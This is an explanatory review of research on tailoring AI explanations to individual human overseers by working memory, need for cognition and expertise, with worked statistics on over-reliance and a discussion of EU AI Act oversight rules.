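# Tailoring AI explanations to individual overseers: effects on performance and the risk of incomplete understanding

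## What it means to tailor an explanation to an overseer

Explainable AI is the field that develops ways to show people how an AI system works or why it produced a particular output. Every user usually sees the same explanation. Tailoring, which some papers call personalisation, means changing an explanation's delivery, form or content to suit one person. The case for tailoring starts from studies in which some users neither wanted explanations nor gained from them. Conati, Verbert and colleagues cite such studies in *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, along with evidence that cognitive abilities and personality account for part of the difference between users, even when the system and the task stay the same.

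An overseer is a person responsible for judging an AI system's outputs or conduct and for intervening when they are wrong. Misunderstanding an explanation can have more serious consequences for an overseer than for an ordinary user. A listener who misunderstands why a song was recommended ends up with a worse playlist, while an overseer who misunderstands the reason for a scan result can fail to notice that the AI missed a brain haemorrhage. A tailored explanation therefore has to do more than suit the overseer. It should help her catch more errors than an untailored one would, or at least as many.

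### What overseers need explanations for

Overseers are typically either domain experts, who can judge an output from their own knowledge of the field, or people specially trained to spot AI failures, according to Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning that her actions can change what the system does or what follows from it, so pressing a broken stop button does not count. She needs epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation she is deciding about. She also needs self-control, meaning that she can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Someone who is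 severely sleep-deprived, or whose job is so dull that her mind wanders, may lack it. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. This analysis is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues say that how particular working conditions affect these four requirements still needs a good deal of empirical research.

In Sterz and colleagues' table of what helps and hinders oversight, an understandable system improves epistemic access but none of the other three conditions. Even a well-tailored explanation can't fix a broken stop button, for example. But an overseer can learn from it what the system is doing, what might go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. She needs to know only enough to do her job, so her understanding can be considered incomplete when she lacks a fact about the system or its output that would change her decision.

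Faas and colleagues held four design workshops with experts in computer science and psychology, which provide some evidence of what overseers want. Participants oversaw an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for undeserved points using what they knew about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Insight into the AI's capabilities and decision process was one of four things they wanted from an interface. This is weaker evidence for tailoring than a finding that such insight helps overseers catch more errors.

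*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on the four conditions but divides oversight among several people. In its framework, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient does real-time oversight. A developer who watches for declining accuracy over many patients does systemic oversight, and a hospital's compliance officer enforces the rules. An explanation of a single scan is useful to the radiologist but nearly useless to the developer, so an overseer's role determines much of what her explanation must contain, even before anyone measures her individual traits. The framework also divides epistemic access into three steps. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harms rarer and less severe, and they warn that explanations do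 not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention.

European law will require some of this understanding. The AI Act's rules on human oversight, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, require providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly, all "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues point out that this list omits the system's input. Under the companion rules in RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, the organisations that use the system, called deployers, must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must be concise, complete and comprehensible to them, which leaves little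 room for simplifying by omission. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the wording of both articles unchanged but postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Neither article requires an explanation to fit an individual. The closest requirement is in the amended Article 4, under which providers and deployers must consider their staff's technical knowledge and experience when they support AI literacy.

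### Traits, and how researchers measure them

A trait is a fairly stable characteristic of a person. Sterz and colleagues discuss six individual factors in oversight: training, domain expertise, conscientiousness, exhaustion, motivation and automation bias, which is the habit of relying on a system's output instead of looking at the evidence. Of these, only conscientiousness is clearly a trait, though domain expertise could count as one even though it changes with learning. Employers provide training, exhaustion comes and goes, and automation bias grows when a system has been reliable for a long time. In their account, expertise improves epistemic access and sometimes causal power, while conscientiousness helps with every condition except causal power.

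That list mentions cognitive abilities in passing but omits two traits that recur in the experiments, working memory capacity and need for cognition. Working memory capacity is how much information a person can hold and manipulate at once. Researchers measure it with tests, such as keeping a set of items in mind over a short delay. A visual version uses shapes or colours and suits studies of charts. Need for cognition is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking, measured by a questionnaire on which people rate how well statements about thinking describe them. Researchers also use questionnaires to measure conscientiousness, the tendency to be self-disciplined and orderly and to follow rules, usually together with the other four "Big Five" personality dimensions (agreeableness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness). They use tests to measure reading proficiency and perceptual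 speed, which is how fast someone takes in visual information. To measure expertise, some researchers test knowledge, some go by qualifications, and some ask people to rate their own ability, which mixes expertise with confidence.

The difference between a test and a questionnaire would matter more in a workplace than in a laboratory, because people who want an oversight job have a strong reason to describe themselves as conscientious and fond of hard thinking. Online volunteers have little reason to distort their answers.

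A system could instead infer traits from behaviour. Conati and colleagues report a classifier that distinguished high from low need for cognition with 67% accuracy from eye-tracking data, though only after it had processed most of the session. In preliminary work, they predicted reading proficiency with 68% accuracy after 30 seconds of eye-tracking, and conscientiousness with 85% accuracy after about two minutes of logged actions. At 67 or 68% accuracy, about one person in three would get an explanation tailored to the wrong level of the trait. They also argue that a system should eventually adapt to short-term states, such as attention and emotion, as well as traits. States may be as important for oversight, since a working memory score on file doesn't show that an overseer is tired after six hours of work.

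### The kinds of explanation that recur

Suppose an AI advises a loan officer to refuse an application. A feature-importance explanation gives each input a score for how strongly it affected the result. Missed payments might count strongly towards refusal, and income slightly towards approval. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an outcome. The first question might be whether the applicant missed more than two payments last year and, if she did, the next might be whether her income is below 30,000 euros. If both answers are yes, the outcome is refusal. The tree may be the system itself or a simpler imitation, which will sometimes give a different result. A counterfactual explanation states a small change in the input that would have changed the output, for instance that the AI would have advised approval if the applicant had missed one fewer payment.

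Any of these can cover one case or the whole model, which researchers call local and global explanations. The loan officer may want a local explanation to decide about this applicant. She needs a global one to learn that the model does badly with self-employed people, because from single-case explanations she would learn this only if she happened to spot the pattern.

Language models also provide explanations in prose and reasoning traces, which are the text a model writes before its answer. Prose is the easiest kind of explanation to tailor because a model can rewrite it for any reader in seconds. Neither the prose nor the trace is guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer.

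All of these explanations leave information out even before they are tailored. The importance scores for one applicant don't show how many missed payments would have been acceptable. The counterfactual does show this, but it omits nearly everything else in the applicant's file.

### Delivery, form and content

Tailoring can change an explanation's delivery, form, or content. Delivery covers whether and when the explanation appears, and whether the overseer has to click to see it. Changing the form might mean replacing a table with a bar chart of the same numbers, or jargon with plain words. Changing the content means changing which facts the explanation includes.

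Changing the delivery or form of a plain explanation, as defined here, leaves its facts the same. Changing its content can add facts, such as a definition for a newcomer, or remove them. The overseer cannot learn the removed facts from the tailored explanation, however carefully she reads it. If one of those facts would have changed her decision, her understanding is incomplete, and she probably does not know that it is.

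Bad delivery and bad form also do damage. The overseer may never open the panel, or a chart may make the most important number hard to find. But she or a colleague can still find the information later. In terms of the steps that Gaube and colleagues distinguish, delivery mostly affects whether she detects information, form affects how she interprets it, and only content affects whether it is available at all.

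A change meant to affect only the form of an explanation can easily change its content too. Replacing "62% confident" with "fairly confident" makes the wording friendlier but removes the exact figure. Conati and colleagues suggest less text and more figures for weaker readers. Replacing a paragraph with a diagram that carries the same rules changes the form, while simply deleting the paragraph changes the content. A rough test is whether someone could reconstruct every statement in the plain version from the tailored one. It also matters who removes the content, because an overseer who hides a panel herself at least knows that it exists. Sterz and colleagues think it helps oversight if overseers can adapt the interface themselves, for instance to display additional information.

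### Five outcomes and a worked example

Studies of tailoring report at least five outcomes. Preference is which explanation people like or choose. Perceived understanding is how well they say they understand the system, usually given as a rating. Tested understanding is how well they answer questions about the system or predict what it will do. Task performance is how accurate or fast their decisions are when they work with the AI. The over-reliance rate, which some papers call inappropriate compliance, is the share of wrong AI advice that people accept.

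Preference and perceived understanding are largely self-reported, and a good score on either may accompany a bad score on another measure. In a driving-simulator experiment described in a later section, preference and performance did not match. The name of a measure can also be misleading. In a music-recommender study that Conati and colleagues summarise, "performance" meant the listeners' own confidence in the playlists they had made.

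Task performance and the over-reliance rate can also diverge. In a hypothetical example, an AI gives an overseer 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. She goes through them once with a plain explanation and once with a tailored one that she finds more pleasing.

| | Plain | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she accepts (of 80) | 72 | 79 |
| Right recommendations she rejects | 8 | 1 |
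| Wrong recommendations she rejects (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations she accepts | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 83 |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 80% |

Accuracy hardly moves, while the errors she catches fall from 12 to 4. The reason lies in how accuracy adds up. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, a the share of right ones she accepts and r the share of wrong ones she rejects, then

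accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r.

With p at 0.8, a change in a affects accuracy four times as much as an equal change in r. The imbalance grows as the AI becomes more accurate. If the overseer's habits stay the same and the AI is right 95% of the time, her accuracy is about 88.5% with the plain explanation and 94.8% with the tailored one. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would recommend the tailored version, although it still doubles the share of the AI's errors that the overseer misses.

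Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, which makes it possible to check whether the tailored explanation made the overseer worse at telling right advice from wrong or only less willing to object. The standard measure of discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong recommendations she rejects, F is the share of right ones she rejects, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Her d′ is about 1.5 with the plain explanation and 1.4 with the tailored one, so she discriminates almost as well. The main change is that she wants more evidence before she rejects a recommendation, and a test of her understanding might well miss that.

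With the tailored explanation, she rejects seven fewer correct recommendations but accepts eight more wrong ones. The explanation therefore does more harm overall if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than seven-eighths as harmful as rejecting a correct one. The two errors might be about equally harmful in a bank, but in a scan room one is probably much worse than the other. Which one is worse depends on whether the AI's mistake was to report a bleed that isn't there or to miss one that is.

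## Do working memory and thinking style predict who benefits?

Tailoring explanations to a trait makes sense only if the trait changes which explanation works best. For example, a bar chart might work better for overseers with high working memory capacity and a short paragraph for those with low capacity. If overseers with high capacity caught more AI errors whichever explanation they saw, an employer could use working memory capacity to choose overseers, but would have no reason to show different people different explanations.

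Statisticians call a general advantage for high scorers a main effect of the trait. When the benefit of an explanation depends on the trait, they call it an interaction. If a bar chart helps high scorers a lot and low scorers a little, that is an interaction, but everyone should still get the bar chart. Tailoring is useful only if high and low scorers do best with different explanations, which is called a crossover interaction, and few researchers have looked for one.

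### Working memory and the wish for explanations

Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues tested whether people with more working memory capacity want more explanation in *Working memory and the need for explainable AI* (2025). They expected so, because such people can better manage the effort of thinking about it. They recruited 237 adults through a German university and an online panel, and kept 215 after removing those with missing data or outlying memory scores. Participants saw three to six numbers, one at a time, in the boxes of a three-by-three grid, and then had to recall which number had been in which box. They also read three short stories, each about a different AI: one that checks skin for cancer, one that chooses social media posts and one that sets car insurance prices. For each story, they rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for them to understand how the AI reached its decisions.

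Memory scores had almost no relation to these ratings. The correlations, adjusted for age, were 0.01 for skin cancer, −0.07 for social media and −0.01 for insurance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With 215 people, the margin of error is about ±0.13, so a positive correlation much above 0.15 is unlikely in any of the three stories. Ratings varied more with the subject of the story, averaging 7.3 for skin cancer, 7.6 for insurance and 6.2 for social media.

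This is fairly good evidence that working memory doesn't predict how much explanation people say they want. It doesn't show who benefits from explanations, because the participants never saw one or made a decision with an AI's help. Only nine participants had experience with AI skin screening, and only six with AI-priced car insurance.

The study may also have missed an effect among people with low working memory capacity. Two-thirds of the sample had a German university entrance qualification, and Liebherr and colleagues suggest that most participants had enough working memory to follow an explanation. The average memory score was 45 out of 60, so the outliers the researchers removed were probably low scorers, who are the most likely to struggle with a complicated explanation.

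They also asked four questions about "intellect", a person's view of her own cognitive ability. Intellect had a weak positive correlation (0.14) with wanting an explanation in the insurance story and none in the other two. The correlation was statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. But six correlations were tested, and if all six pairs were unrelated, the chance of at least one passing the threshold would be about one in four.

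Liebherr and colleagues review earlier research on automation, which is closer to what overseers do. In those experiments, people with more working memory performed better whatever the degree of automation. This is a main effect, so it doesn't support tailoring. One experiment also linked lower working memory to greater trust in the automation. The researchers suggested that these people had to trust the system because they depended on it more. An overseer in that position might well need extra support, but not necessarily a different explanation.

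### Delivery riders and the overload claim

A larger experiment seems to show that limited working memory makes detailed explanations backfire. Yang, Lu and Cooke (2026), in *Demystifying AI for the Workforce*, studied 1,107 gig workers from a food-delivery platform in China. According to the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, in the scenario an AI fines a rider for a late delivery and then explains the fine. The explanations varied in two ways. A factual explanation might state that the delivery was three minutes late and the rules therefore required a fine. A counterfactual one would add that the rider could have avoided the fine by taking only orders she could finish on time. A local explanation gave the exact delay, such as 3 minutes and 15 seconds, while a global one stated only that late deliveries generally lead to fines.

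Riders accepted the decision more readily after counterfactual explanations than after factual ones, and after local explanations than after global ones. Combining local and counterfactual explanations weakened both effects. Yang and colleagues draw on cognitive load theory, which holds that people learn and reason worse when a task demands more working memory than they have. According to *Dong-A Ilbo*, imagining an alternative while processing precise personal data overloads the rider. In Macquarie University's *TMI AI* (2026), Lu similarly attributes the result to mental effort that "outweighs the benefit of the information".

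Yang and colleagues appear to have inferred the overload rather than measured it. Their abstract lists acceptance and relations with management as outcomes, but no measure of mental effort. Their own summary, *When AI Becomes Your Boss* (Journal of Management Studies), states that the combination produced cognitive overload but gives no score for it. A follow-up study with a simpler scenario found the same pattern of acceptance, which makes the pattern more credible but doesn't identify its cause. Being told exactly how late you were and then how you could have avoided it may just feel like being blamed twice. If overload is the cause, the drop in acceptance should be largest among riders with low working memory capacity. A short memory test would have been enough to check this.

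Even if riders were overloaded, acceptance would be the wrong outcome for oversight. A rider is subject to the AI's decision, while an overseer has to judge it, and a rider who refuses to accept an unjustified fine is doing what an overseer should do. The same summary also shows how a more acceptable explanation can be less informative. In its hypothetical example, a rider called Alex has seen his rating fall. The summary criticises an explanation that mentions his slower times in the downtown zone and his unusual rate of accepting orders, and prefers one that only advises him to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. The advice is easier to follow in traffic, but it changes the explanation's content as well as its form. It omits the downtown delays, so Alex couldn't use it to notice that the system had, say, penalised him for a closed road.

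### Need for cognition in loan and hiring decisions

Cau and Spano (2025) provide evidence on need for cognition and decisions in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They asked 288 online volunteers to approve or reject loan applications, each described by eleven attributes. One group worked alone. A second saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its overall accuracy. The other four groups each saw all of this plus one kind of explanation: three similar past applicants, a feature-importance chart, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals. Everyone did eight practice cases with feedback, then eight more without it. The volunteers earned a small bonus for each correct decision, but they had little experience of loan approval.

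The task was well suited to revealing over-reliance because participants were told that the AI was 83% accurate, but it was right on only five of the eight cases Cau and Spano chose. Participants with AI advice accepted its three wrong recommendations about 77% of the time on average and decided correctly in only about 52% of all cases.

Cau and Spano measured need for cognition with a six-item questionnaire and split participants into low and high scorers at the median. They predicted that high scorers would use the explanations to make more accurate decisions and would find the task easier. Neither prediction held, as the differences between the groups in accuracy (p = .78) and cognitive load (p = .47) were both close to zero. They measured cognitive load with a single difficulty rating from 1 to 7. Both groups ranked the information in the same order of importance, with the applicant's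 details first, the explanation second and the AI's recommendation, confidence and accuracy last.

Based on the reported standard error, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about four percentage points worse for high scorers to about six points better. A large general advantage for people who enjoy thinking is therefore unlikely on this task. Cau and Spano offer two possible reasons why their result differs from earlier findings in music recommendation, nutrition and a tutoring system described in a later section. The loan task may have been so complex and unfamiliar that the trait no longer mattered, or the trait may not reliably predict decisions made with AI.

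The study tested whether high scorers would be more accurate with explanations in general, not whether high and low scorers need different ones. Only about 24 high scorers and 24 low scorers saw each kind of explanation. High scorers could have done better with one kind and low scorers with another, and the two groups could still have had the same average accuracy. In exploratory analyses, counterfactuals were associated with higher accuracy, although participants rated them as harder to understand than feature-importance charts. If that benefit proved real and general, the right policy would be to show everyone counterfactuals rather than tailor explanations.

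In a second paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) did test for an interaction. They combined some of the loan data with data from a similar study of job-applicant screening, giving 242 participants. They compared local feature-importance explanations with "model-centric" ones based on more general rules or summaries. When the AI was right, people made more accurate decisions with local explanations. When it was wrong and reported low confidence, the effect depended on need for cognition. Local explanations made low scorers less likely to copy the wrong recommendation and high scorers more likely to copy it (p = .041). Cau and Spano suggest that low scorers benefit from concrete detail, while high scorers engage with it so thoroughly that they persuade themselves that the AI is right.

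This is the crossover that tailoring requires, and it concerns over-reliance, the outcome that matters most to an overseer. But the evidence is thin, coming from only 133 decisions. The interaction has an odds ratio of 5.2, meaning that local explanations multiplied the odds of copying the AI by about five times as much for high scorers as for low scorers. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 25, so the true interaction could be trivial or very large. Taken alone, the benefit to low scorers was not significant (p = .10).

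The reported figures are also inconsistent with one another, as the over-reliance rates below show. The right-hand column is calculated from the coefficients in the paper's regression table, which uses the hiring task as the baseline.

| Group and explanation | Rate given in the text | Rate implied by the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorers, model-centric | 28% | 81% |
| Low scorers, local | 11% | 62% |
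| High scorers, model-centric | 17% | 67% |
| High scorers, local | 24% | 80% |

The crossover appears in both columns, but most people resist the AI's errors in one and accept them in the other. The higher acceptance rates fit the original loan study better, because 72% of its participants accepted the one wrong recommendation the AI made with low confidence. It is also unclear how Cau and Spano entered the trait into the model, because they describe a median split in one place and a standardised score in another, and label the table as comparing the "tails" of the distribution.

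They propose emphasising local explanations for low scorers and withholding or rewording them for high scorers when the AI is unsure. A bank that did this on current evidence would be hiding information from some of the overseers most willing to think things through, because of a result that might not replicate.

### Does any user characteristic matter?

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked whether personal characteristics matter enough to justify personalising explanations. Their 149 online participants had 20 minutes to review up to 100 internet comments that an AI had classified as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the interface highlighted the ten words that contributed most to the classification and showed their weights in a bar chart. Participants could overrule the AI, change the weights or add words. The task resembles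 a content moderator's work, though the participants were not professionals.

Nimmo and colleagues recorded age, gender, experience with AI and the Big Five personality traits. They measured engagement, trust, perceived understanding and tested understanding, the last with twelve questions worth up to 15 points in total. Only age and openness predicted tested understanding. In the model that included personality and age, scores were about half a point lower for each additional ten years of age, and for each additional point on the seven-point openness scale. Together, the characteristics in that model accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users may be more alike than different, and they question whether fine-grained personalisation is worth pursuing.

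The result for openness is surprising, since openness includes curiosity and an interest in new ideas. The way it was measured may partly explain this. The study used a ten-item questionnaire for all five traits, which the researchers note is less robust for openness than longer ones. They didn't measure working memory or need for cognition, so the results don't rule out either as a predictor of who benefits.

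The correlation between perceived and tested understanding was 0.01, a more useful result for oversight. Participants who said they understood the AI well did no better on the questions than those who said they didn't. If overseers are like these participants, a system that tailored its explanations by asking them how well they had understood would be relying on answers unrelated to what they knew.

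Everyone in this experiment saw the same kind of explanation, so Nimmo and colleagues could learn who understood it best, but not whether older or more open participants would have done better with a different kind. Their scepticism about personalisation is a reasonable judgement about where to direct research effort. But as a test of tailoring, their experiment has the same limitation as the loan study, because a characteristic that has no effect on average scores can still determine which explanation suits a person.

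In *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, Farmer and Ho (2025) measured complementarity, which occurs when a person and an AI together perform better than either would alone. On a geography-guessing task, they found that the effect of an explanation's modality, roughly the form it takes, depended on user characteristics such as openness and experience. They conclude that tailoring explanations could improve joint performance.

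This study's design and outcome come closest to the premise of any here. However, its abstract omits the sample size, the effect sizes, and which people gained from which modality. The finding makes tailoring plausible but doesn't show how to do it, and locating a photograph is very different from supervising a medical AI. Experience also differs from openness as a predictor because overseers gain it on the job.

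### Why null results are hard to read

A study can easily be large enough to show that an explanation helps on average but far too small to show that it helps some people more than others. For example, a balanced two-by-two experiment might divide N people equally into low and high scorers on a trait, then show explanation A to half of each group and explanation B to the other half. Each of the four cells then contains N/4 people. If performance scores within a cell have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of each cell's average is 4σ²/N.

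The researcher estimates the average benefit of A over B by comparing the half of the sample that saw A with the half that saw B. This difference has a standard error of 2σ/√N. She estimates the interaction by calculating the benefit of A separately for low and high scorers and subtracting one from the other. The variances of the four cell averages add up to 16σ²/N, so the standard error is 4σ/√N.

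The interaction estimate is therefore twice as uncertain as the simple difference. Because precision improves with the square root of N, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many people, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many. The table shows how many people are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, with benefits in standard deviations.

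| Benefit of A to low scorers | Benefit of A to high scorers | Quantity tested | Size | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.375 | Average benefit | 0.5 | 128 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | Difference in benefit | 0.25 | 2,048 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | Difference in benefit | 0.5 | 512 |

The first two rows describe the same scenario, in which A is better for everyone and tailoring would be pointless. The third is a crossover, where tailoring would help. Detecting it takes fewer people than detecting the milder interaction above it, but still requires 512, more than Cau and Spano or Nimmo and colleagues had. Comparing two of the explanations in the loan study across low and high scorers would involve only about 96 people. With that sample, the difference in benefit would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detection, which is probably larger than most differences between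 explanations.

Imprecise measurement also makes it harder to detect whether a trait predicts who benefits. A six-item questionnaire is a noisy measure of a trait, and splitting people at the median treats someone just below it the same as someone with the lowest score. For a normally distributed trait, a median split reduces the observed correlation with an outcome by about 20%, which loses as much precision as dropping over a third of the participants.

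Small samples distort positive results too. In the analysis of 133 decisions, the standard error was so large that only an odds ratio above about 4.8 could have been significant, and the reported value was 5.2. If the true interaction is modest, any study of that size that detects it must overestimate it.

The null results therefore leave open whether working memory or need for cognition predicts who benefits from which explanation. The one reported crossover for need for cognition is fragile, so employers don't yet have a reliable basis for tailoring explanations by either trait.

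The guess would also need to be much more accurate than chance to be worth making. In the crossover in the table, showing A to low scorers and B to high scorers improves average performance by 0.125 standard deviations over showing everyone the same explanation, assuming the system classifies everyone correctly. At the 67% accuracy that Conati and colleagues achieved when predicting need for cognition from eye-tracking, the average gain would fall to about 0.04 standard deviations.

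## Explanations matched to expertise

There is a stronger case for tailoring explanations to expertise than to working memory or need for cognition, because educational psychologists have found the crossover that tailoring requires. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews teaching experiments and reports that some techniques that work very well for beginners don't help more experienced learners, and can even harm them. For example, a beginner in algebra may learn most from a fully worked solution, while someone who knows the method learns more by solving the problem herself.

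### Why help for novices can hinder experts

The proposed mechanism depends on the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few unfamiliar items at once. Schemas, which are organised knowledge stored in long-term memory, ease this limit by letting a person treat many details as one item. A novice has no schema for the problem, so she has to keep track of the details separately. Guidance shows how they fit together, which frees some of her working memory for learning. An expert already has the schema, but she still has to read the guidance and match it to what she knows, which uses working memory she needs for the problem itself.

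Suppose an AI reports a "hyperdense crescent over the left hemisphere, likely acute subdural haemorrhage" on a head scan. A longer version adds that hyperdense means brighter than normal brain tissue, that fresh blood looks bright, that blood beneath the brain's outer covering spreads into a crescent, and that a lens shape would suggest blood outside that covering. A trainee given the short version has to work out several terms while she searches the image, but with the longer one she knows to look for a bright crescent. A neuroradiologist recognises the short version as a single familiar pattern. The longer one makes her read four statements she already knows while she is trying to decide whether the bright line is blood or a flaw in the image.

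According to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning & the Brain post for teachers, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod tested the effect by pooling 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. They found that learners with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support. The post also offers a motivational account, in which support makes novices feel more competent but makes experts feel less autonomous. Both accounts favor letting experts hide the extra text, so that they neither have to process it nor feel that it is forced on them.

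This research measures how much people learn, whereas an overseer has to judge whether a particular output is correct. An explanation that teaches a trainee a lot about haemorrhages won't necessarily help her notice that the AI has missed one.

### A workplace assistant with different answers for novices and experts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, matched explanations to expertise in an AI assistant for a business platform that manages customer data. "Passive" means that the system adapts automatically, without user controls. For novices, the researchers told the assistant to avoid jargon, give more detail and step-by-step directions, and use tables where they helped. For experts, they told it to offer deeper knowledge of the subject, use jargon freely and be brief. The instructions for intermediate users fell in between. These instructions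 change an explanation's content as well as its form.

People can be experts in one part of the platform and novices in another. One component therefore chose the explanation's content based on the user's expertise in the subject of her question, while another chose its style based on her overall expertise.

In early tests the assistant didn't reliably follow the style instructions, so Li and colleagues searched for a better prompt automatically. They used an optimisation tool called DSPy, with a small language model proposing 15 wordings, and tested these on 150 queries. They paired each query with assumed novice or expert preferences, such as "more readable", and generated one answer with the new wording and one without it. The wording complied if its answer scored further in the preferred direction on a readability formula than the answer without it. They scored jargon and length the same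 way, and chose the wording with the best average compliance. Compliance on readability rose from 53.1% to 75.8%, while compliance on jargon fell from 78.1% to 75.8% and compliance on length stayed at 100%.

This procedure optimises an answer's surface features. The readability formula depends on word and sentence length, so dropping an awkward caveat could improve an answer's score, and the compliance score would not penalise the omission.

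To test the result, Li and colleagues recruited 16 users of the platform. Three experts completed the exam without the assistant, which left five novices, four intermediates and four experts, nearly all of them engineers. Each answered two sets of eight certification questions of similar difficulty, with ten minutes per set. They had the standard assistant for one set and the tailored one for the other, and a coin flip decided the order. The scores cover only the questions on which people consulted the assistant.

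| Group | People | Standard assistant | Tailored assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5 | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediates | 4 | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts | 4 | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| Overall | 13 | 58.1% | 62.0% |

The researchers report no significance test for these scores, and the differences are tiny in absolute terms. With at most eight questions per person, the five novices together gave fewer than three extra correct answers, and one lucky guess could account for a good part of that gain.

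They also conclude that tailoring moderately reduced task load, measured with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on six kinds of demand. But the average of the six ratings fell only from 4.11 to 4.04, and two-thirds of that fall came from physical demand, which hardly matters in a multiple-choice exam. People felt slightly less rushed and more successful with the tailored assistant, but they also reported more frustration and more mental demand, which rose from 5.00 to 5.31 overall and from 5.22 to 5.66 among novices and intermediates.

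Ratings of the answers were mixed too. On five-point scales, helpfulness rose from 2.84 to 3.08 and relevance from 3.00 to 3.07, while ease of understanding fell from 3.61 to 3.46. Experts rated the tailored answers as a better fit for their expertise (3.00 against 2.25), but novices rated them as a worse fit (3.00 against 3.60), even though the system had simplified the answers for them.

### Detail under time pressure

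Li and colleagues attribute the novices' difficulties to length and delay. The answers for novices contained more examples and explanations, and the tailored system took longer to respond because it made additional calls to a language model. Novices had ten minutes for eight questions, or 75 seconds each to read the question, write a query, wait for the answer, read it and choose an option. At that pace, an example that would help a novice who had two minutes to study it only slows them down.

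The tailored answers also left people with more to work out. When participants hadn't already known an answer, they said the standard assistant gave it to them directly in 47.3% of cases, compared with 23.1% for the tailored one. The share of answers they extrapolated from the assistant's response rose from 18.2% to 34.6% with tailoring. Li and colleagues suggest that tailoring may encourage deeper thinking. That would be welcome in an overseer, who is supposed to think about the answer rather than copy it, but it takes time that participants didn't have in the exam.

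In a follow-up without a time limit, four of the novices compared standard and tailored answers to some of their own earlier queries. They found the tailored answer more helpful in 78.6% of comparisons and easier to understand in 85.7%. They liked the examples, the step-by-step directions and the reasons an option was correct.

But the follow-up changed more than the time limit. Participants saw two finished answers side by side, so there was no delay, and the researchers used only queries on which the assistant had been helpful. The percentages correspond to about 14 comparisons. Nobody took another exam, so the result shows what four people preferred when they had time to read, not whether they would have scored higher. Time pressure could plausibly explain the difference, but confirming this would require an experiment that varied only the time limit.

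If the explanation is right, it matters for oversight because overseers often have little time. Participants in Faas and colleagues' grading workshops had about 15 seconds per answer. Li and colleagues recommend letting users control features such as length, which would let a novice ask for the short version when she is busy and the long one when she isn't.

The exam provides much less evidence about whether people can catch an AI's mistakes. One of the researchers had tried the questions with the standard assistant's help and discarded those still answered incorrectly, which made misleading answers less likely. Li and colleagues observed that experts mostly used the assistant to check what they already believed, and were more likely than the others to recognise and ignore its fabrications. They give no figures for this, but it suggests that the people who received the simplest explanations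 were also the least able to tell when the assistant was wrong.

### Physicians and annotated X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that compared specialists with non-specialists at reading chest X-rays. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. Each participant reviewed eight cases, each with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. In half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area behind the diagnosis. Labels attributed the advice to either an AI or an experienced radiologist, but a senior radiologist had prepared all of it.

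The arrows improved the non-specialists' accuracy by 5.7% (p = .042) and the radiologists' by 3.4% (p = .120). This is weak evidence that the two groups need different explanations. Only the non-specialists' improvement was statistically significant, but the reported analysis didn't test whether the two improvements differed, and the gap between them is only 2.3%. Radiologists also had less room to improve because they already got most cases right. The arrows seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case.

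Both groups did better with arrows on average, so the sensible policy would be to show arrows to everyone. This doesn't contradict the expertise reversal effect, because the harm to experts is thought to come from having to process redundant material, and a radiologist can dismiss an arrow at a glance but not three paragraphs of text.

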